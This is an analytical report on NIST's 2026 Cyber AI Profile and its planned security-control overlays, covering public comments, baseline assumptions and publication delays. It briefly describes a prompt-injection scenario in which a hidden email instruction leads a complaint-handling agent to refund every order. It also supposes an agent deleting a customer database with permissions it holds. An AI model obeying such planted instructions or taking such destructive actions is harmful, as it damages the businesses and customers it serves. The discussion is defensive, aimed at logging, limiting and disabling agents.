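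In this entry, NIST wants organizations to protect information that attackers could use to compromise the privacy of the data or the model. Tests could look for places where an attacker can add data to the model to extract more from it later. In support, NIST cites its taxonomy: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". How often to test depends on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system, but NIST gives no number. It also doesn't describe a test in detail or suggest a limit on queries, so an organization would have to design the test itself.

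The entry applies to deployment and maintenance but not to training. NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during development, when ordinary IT safeguards may be able to prevent it. This is reasonable for exfiltration through a model's responses, since outsiders cannot yet query the model, but less convincing for training data, which a thief could copy in full before the system goes into use.

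#### The other candidates

The outline lists 48 more controls and enhancements that NIST might add, which would bring the total to 59. Some are clearly relevant to AI, such as SI-10, which covers checks on input, and SR-04, which covers the origin of components. Others, such as automatic voltage controls for power equipment, seem hard to fit with Pillitteri's aim of covering only what is different about AI. NIST called the candidates "parking lot" controls and asked workshop participants whether the list was too long, and whether there was a "magic number" beyond which an overlay would become overwhelming.

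### The moderate-baseline assumption

The overlay assumes that the organization using it has moderate-impact AI systems and has already put the moderate baseline in place. In September, Pillitteri and Vassilev had assumed only that an organization had a security program, had chosen controls to manage its risks and had a process for checking them. NIST added the moderate baseline to these assumptions in January and said it would revisit that assumption in light of feedback.

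Starting from a fixed baseline keeps the overlay short, because NIST doesn't need to explain passwords or backups again. It also lets readers see which controls are additional. Federal agencies and their contractors, the traditional users of SP 800-53, already know the baseline.

The first assumption will not always hold, because two systems of the same type can differ greatly in impact depending on what they do. A model that schedules repairs for office printers may be low-impact, while one that schedules inspections of aircraft engines could be high-impact. An airline could start from the stricter high baseline and add the overlay, but NIST would not have chosen the overlay's controls with severe harm in mind.

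The second assumption is a bigger problem for small companies, many of which have never used SP 800-53. They might take the overlay for a complete list of safeguards, when it is only a supplement. NIST allows the overlay to include an enhancement, such as SC-07(10), without its basic control because it assumes the underlying IT system already has that control. A company without SC-07 could carefully test whether users can extract information from its model while leaving the model file open to anyone on the internet.

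One remedy would be to list the prerequisites for each control. The template already has a line for assumptions, where the entry for SC-07(10) could name SC-07. A small company could then check a short list of prerequisites without first adopting the entire baseline.

NIST raised similar doubts at the January workshop. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop #2* (2026) agenda, Pillitteri presented the breakout session on COSAiS and Alicia Dawson of MITRE facilitated it. NIST ran the session three times, for 65 minutes each, and participants could attend three of the day's four topics. The discussion questions, in NIST's slides, included:

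- Does the moderate baseline adequately capture the risks of AI systems, and what might it miss?
- What could NIST use in its place?
- Can readers quickly tell which guidance is specific to AI and which comes from existing controls?
- Would the worked examples help an organization make risk decisions that it could defend?
- If SP 800-53 itself fails to cover an AI risk, should NIST change the catalogue, use the overlay or write a separate resource?

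The last question matters because an overlay can only select and adjust existing controls. In the outline, NIST had also invited suggestions for new ones.

NIST's published accounts give little sign of how participants answered the questions about the baseline. IR 8607, the August 2026 workshop report by Megas and colleagues, summarizes an update on COSAiS and ideas for specific, risk-based guidance, but its abstract doesn't mention the baseline. NIST's blog post *Reflections from the Second NIST Cyber AI Profile Workshop* doesn't mention it either, but reports that participants wanted implementation resources, especially for smaller organizations and those already overwhelmed by adopting AI. These organizations are the least likely to have the full baseline in place. Participants also asked NIST not to make the Profile too specific, so the overlays are the natural place for detailed advice.

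### The planned series

In the January outline, NIST proposed five reports, in this order:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and multi-agent systems |

The volume covering the two agent use cases comes last, which is awkward for organizations already running agents. They could borrow from the predictive-AI overlay, where AC-06 already covers AI agents' access, but that overlay has no detailed guidance on what an agent may do with its tools or how several agents should check one another.

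NIST originally aimed to publish the first overlay for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and to hold a workshop by the end of December. It held the workshop in January, with only the outline to discuss. NIST asked for comments on the outline by 13 February and set a new target of April to June 2026, the third quarter of the fiscal year, for drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A. It planned to release the other drafts through 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. NIST missed the new target. In October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered the January outline as the latest document.

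## Comments, revision and delay during 2026

At the workshop on 14 January 2026, four weeks after the preliminary draft came out, participants supported the Profile and thought it would give different industries a shared vocabulary for AI. NIST reported that some organizations had set up governance bodies spanning several disciplines or appointed chief AI officers, but that participants still had questions about who is accountable for the security of AI. Many also found AI tools hard to test.

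NIST received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and during the comment period. There may have been far fewer commenters, since a single letter can raise many points. CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2026), for example, discusses 14 Subcategories in five pages. Several of the published comments came from security companies and trade groups. Another came from Rasmussen, an individual security practitioner, who called the draft well written in *Feedback* (2026).

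NIST held three online sessions on the main disputes, on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May, each limited to 500 participants (NIST, 2026). Before each session, it circulated an essay that summarized the comments, set out options and usually named the one it preferred. These preferences are the best evidence of how the next draft might differ, but NIST could still change them.

### Priorities and "standard practices"

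Commenters asked how NIST had chosen the draft's priorities, and what it meant for one Subcategory to have different priorities in different Focus Areas. Some asked for a fourth priority level. CrowdStrike wanted several outcomes to have priority 1 in all three Focus Areas, including clear security roles, threat intelligence and network monitoring. It sells threat intelligence and monitoring, so some of these changes would benefit its business.

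In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the 28 April session, NIST considered four options:

- keep the three levels and define them better;
- add a level for work that should come before everything else;
- replace the levels with a scale showing how far AI changes each outcome (minimal, significant or substantial);
- remove the priorities altogether.

NIST preferred to remove the priorities. It argued that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that two Profiles used by the same organization might conflict, and that a task that is urgent today may soon be routine. It also worried that a security team could struggle to get money for something the Profile ranked low. NIST's existing Profiles for satellite networks and for navigation and timing services don't set priorities.

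Removing the priorities would end the argument over how NIST chose them, but it would leave a small company with 106 unranked outcomes and less help in deciding where to start. The scale might have been more useful because it would show where AI calls for a different approach. One of NIST's reasons for removing the priorities is that a technology Profile should emphasize what is specific to AI, but that is at least as good a reason for using the scale.

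The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" also drew objections. Regulated companies may already use it for their legal obligations, and some commenters thought it hid risks such as the theft of model weights. NIST preferred "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified," which is clearer because it describes what NIST found and does not assume agreement on what is standard. But NIST's preferred definition of this phrase adds that an organization's existing security activities are sufficient for AI systems. That doesn't follow, because NIST may have missed something. NIST rejected a more cautious definition that included a reminder to apply existing safeguards to AI components and outputs.

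### AI agents and their identities

Workshop participants thought agents might need special treatment in all three Focus Areas and asked for more examples. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy published summaries of comments from two of its initiatives, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council. The Coalition wanted the Profile to define agents more clearly and discuss their risks under each CSF Function. It also thought the draft failed to address the identity management demands created when agents interact with each other, or the difficulty of telling human and AI identities apart.

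The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, made more detailed requests, according to Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks in CSF 2.0* (2026). ITI wanted organizations to track which tasks people delegate to agents and to watch for unusual speed or behaviour. It also wanted the Profile to cover the software around a model, such as the controllers that direct agents and the stores that hold the agents' memory.

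For the 5 May session, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) considered adding a separate section on agents, adding agents to every Subcategory, or revising only the Subcategories where agents make the most difference. NIST preferred the last option because it thought a separate section would be harder to apply, and that mentioning agents everywhere would give them too much weight compared with other types of AI.

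The essay's examples are much more specific than the preliminary draft:

| Function | Examples of what NIST might add |
|---|---|
| Govern | Decide which actions need human approval; set transaction limits |
| Identify | Give each agent its own identity; list the tools it can use |
| Protect | Use short-lived credentials; keep passwords and keys out of prompts; treat outside content as untrusted |
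| Detect | Log prompts, tool calls, actions and approvals |
| Respond | Disable an agent's identity quickly; suspend its access to tools |
| Recover | Reverse an agent's actions where possible; test it before letting it act alone again |

Suppose a retailer's AI agent for handling complaints reads an email containing a hidden instruction to refund every order. The retailer could treat the email as untrusted, cap refunds and require a person to approve large ones. If the agent still misbehaved, staff could disable its account without shutting down the website.

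Commenters also wanted more on zero trust, a security approach that assumes no user, device or program is trustworthy and checks each request. NIST considered leaving it to other NIST publications, but preferred to add it to selected Subcategories as well. The additions could include access that lasts only as long as a task requires.

A separate NCCoE project is studying how to give agents distinct identities and link them to the people they act for. According to its presentation in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), agents using human credentials can make it impossible to prove who did what. If an assistant pays an invoice through an employee's account, for instance, the records may show only that the employee paid it.

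#### Responses to CAISI's request

CAISI ran its own request for information on agent security in early 2026 and received more than 500 responses. Ben Edelman, its agent security lead, told the 5 May session that the responses would inform the SP 800-53 overlay for agents. The request gave commenters a second way to influence NIST's guidance, this time on specific controls.

*Securing AI Agents* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute's review of the responses, lists a Profile or overlay specifically for agents among the most frequent concrete requests. Respondents also often asked for agent identities and for rules that software enforces regardless of the model's output. For example, a payment system might reject any transfer above $500.

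The responses included some from AI developers and researchers:

- Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents.
- Anthropic and Microsoft argued that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm.
- Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, and contrasted this with today's agents. If NIST measured reliability per action, this would mean between one failure in 1,000 actions and one in 100,000.

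The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition also responded, and the latter wanted any discussion of agent security to start with identity. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* calls for NIST to develop guidance early and revise it often. NIST's plan makes that difficult because the agent overlay is the last volume in the series.

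### Examples or lasting text

At the January workshop, participants asked for use cases, such as securing industrial equipment, but also asked NIST not to make the Profile so specific that it might become outdated. ITI wanted advice on AI that monitors and controls critical infrastructure, including how it should fail safely. Other commenters wanted case studies of real attacks on AI supply chains.

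NIST ruled the attack case studies out of scope, though it said the idea would help future planning. Its proposals for agents are a compromise, with examples only in the rows where they add something. Organizations that wanted more detail had no finished overlay to use. More frequent updates would also ease the conflict, since an outdated example does less harm if NIST can soon replace it. NIST proposed a format that allows for new versions, but no update schedule.

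### Security flaws and other faults

The Hacking Policy Council, which works on vulnerability disclosure and protections for security researchers, wanted NIST to separate security risks from problems such as bias and hallucination. It argued that organizations find, confirm, fix and disclose the two kinds of problem differently. A researcher who discovers that a hidden instruction makes a chatbot reveal customer records might report it privately so that the company can fix it before attackers learn of it. If a hiring model unfairly rejects older applicants, the company may need to review its data and consult its lawyers, and there may be no attacker who could exploit the problem.

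The Council also asked NIST to emphasize AI red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, and to call for protecting people who do this in good faith. It supported rewards for researchers who report flaws specific to AI.

None of the three spring essays proposed where to draw this line, a question NIST first asked in February 2025. Agents make the line harder to draw. An agent might delete a customer database using permissions it legitimately holds, with no attacker involved. The security team would still have to stop the agent and restore the data, which is why Anthropic and Microsoft's point about incident definitions matters.

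NIST has taken a broader view in its work on incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report, IR 8621, that covers attacks on AI as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The report follows a workshop on 14 May that more than 400 people attended. NIST listed updating SP 800-61, its guide to responding to security incidents, as future work. The two approaches are compatible because a company can have one team respond to both kinds of problem and still keep separate rules for disclosing them.

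### Roles and suppliers

ITI wanted a clearer distinction between developers and deployers, since each is better placed to carry out certain controls. For example, a developer can check a model's training data, while a deployer decides which company files the model can read. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted more on governance as a whole, and both groups asked NIST to explain how its frameworks fit together.

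NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the 12 May session proposed using the AI RMF to identify four roles: developers, deployers, governance (such as senior managers and the board) and end users. NIST preferred to include the relevant roles in the Profile's considerations. It acknowledged that assigning them to every Subcategory could make the Profile more complicated and less flexible.

NIST also preferred a separate section on the AI supply chain. A week earlier it had argued against a separate section for agents, partly because readers would find a separate section harder to apply. That objection also applies to the supply chain, which affects many of the same Subcategories.

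Commenters disagreed most directly about AI bills of materials, which list a system's components. Some considered them necessary for audits, while others thought the standards and tools were too immature. CrowdStrike wanted more government guidance before anyone recommended them broadly. NIST preferred to define the term and publish a minimum checklist in an appendix. Its 14 suggested items include the model's version, the sources of its training data and the outside services it uses. NIST admitted that this work might distract from the Profile's main purpose. The checklist might also be too much for a small buyer, who could have trouble getting even half of the information from a supplier.

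### Spreadsheets and machine-readable formats

The preliminary draft was a PDF. Commenters wanted to filter and sort its tables, load them into other software and give them to language models. They suggested formats including Excel, CSV, JSON and XML.

NIST proposed an Excel workbook alongside the PDF, with one sheet showing all three Focus Areas and a separate sheet for each. Users could export it to CSV and convert that to other formats. The combined sheet would suit CrowdStrike, which wanted NIST to tell organizations to work on all three areas at once.

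NIST planned to release the workbook only with the final Profile. Reviewers of the initial public draft would therefore have to work from a PDF again, although a spreadsheet would help them find gaps and inconsistencies. The proposed layouts also have no column for the type of AI. If NIST spreads its advice on agents across selected rows, readers would have to search for the word "agent" to find it.

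### A voluntary Profile as a benchmark

Industry groups mostly described the Profile as a practical aid. ITI expected companies to use it to add AI to their existing security programs and explain the risks to their boards. The software trade association BSA (2026) also supported it and linked it to a wider call for "workable frameworks".

Although the Profile is voluntary, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggested that it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. Suppose a company gave an AI agent unlimited access to customer records and an attacker used the agent to steal them. Customers suing the company could point to the Profile's advice on limiting permissions as evidence that it should have known better.

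Regulators could use it in a similar way. New York's Department of Financial Services encourages the companies it regulates to account for AI in their risk assessments, supplier checks and staff training, according to Mondaq's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*. Some of these companies may already have used a financial-sector Profile that maps the CSF to the department's rules. An examiner who knows that Profile could easily start asking about the Cyber AI Profile.

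The warning is plausible, although it is a prediction about a draft. NIST expects outsiders to check organizations' work against the Profile, since it suggested that assigning roles to Subcategories would help organizations show auditors that someone is responsible for each activity. Removing the priorities would weaken one argument against companies, because plaintiffs could no longer cite an outcome that NIST had ranked 1. The advice would remain, but it would be better evidence that a company had overlooked a known risk than that its safeguard was inadequate.

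NIST has responded to similar concerns elsewhere. On 2 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a revised draft of its CSF Profile for semiconductor manufacturing. In response to comments, it clarified that the Profile was voluntary and non-regulatory, and removed tables that rated how critical each outcome was. The NCCoE also runs the semiconductor project, so the Cyber AI Profile is now more likely to lose its priorities too.

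### The record to December 2026

In January, Supply Chain Connect's *New Cybersecurity Guidance Takes Aim at AI-Related Risk* (2026) reported that NIST would finalize the Profile in 2026. The roadmap from the April session, in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), still showed an initial public draft and a third workshop to come before the final version.

On 3 August, almost three months after the last spring session, NIST published its reports on the first two workshops. The report on the January workshop, by Megas and colleagues, lists governance, the Profile's stability over time and the parts of AI systems open to attack among the main themes.

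An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI". On 20 October, NIST renamed COSAiS as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), and the Profile's project page now uses "Cyber SI Profile". The overlays still cover the same five use cases, and the new term does not limit either project to systems more capable than people.

By mid-November, more than nine months after comments closed, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and had only the preliminary draft. On 2 December, the overlay page still listed no draft of IR 8605 or any of its volumes, although in May NIST had planned to publish the whole series between 2026 and early 2027. Neither page gives a reason for the delay.

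The November draft of the new edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, open for comment until 18 December, has a separate index of attacks on agents. This could help the overlay team choose controls for the agent volume. The team may also need to do more work on the predictive-AI overlay, because its outline cites the 2025 edition.
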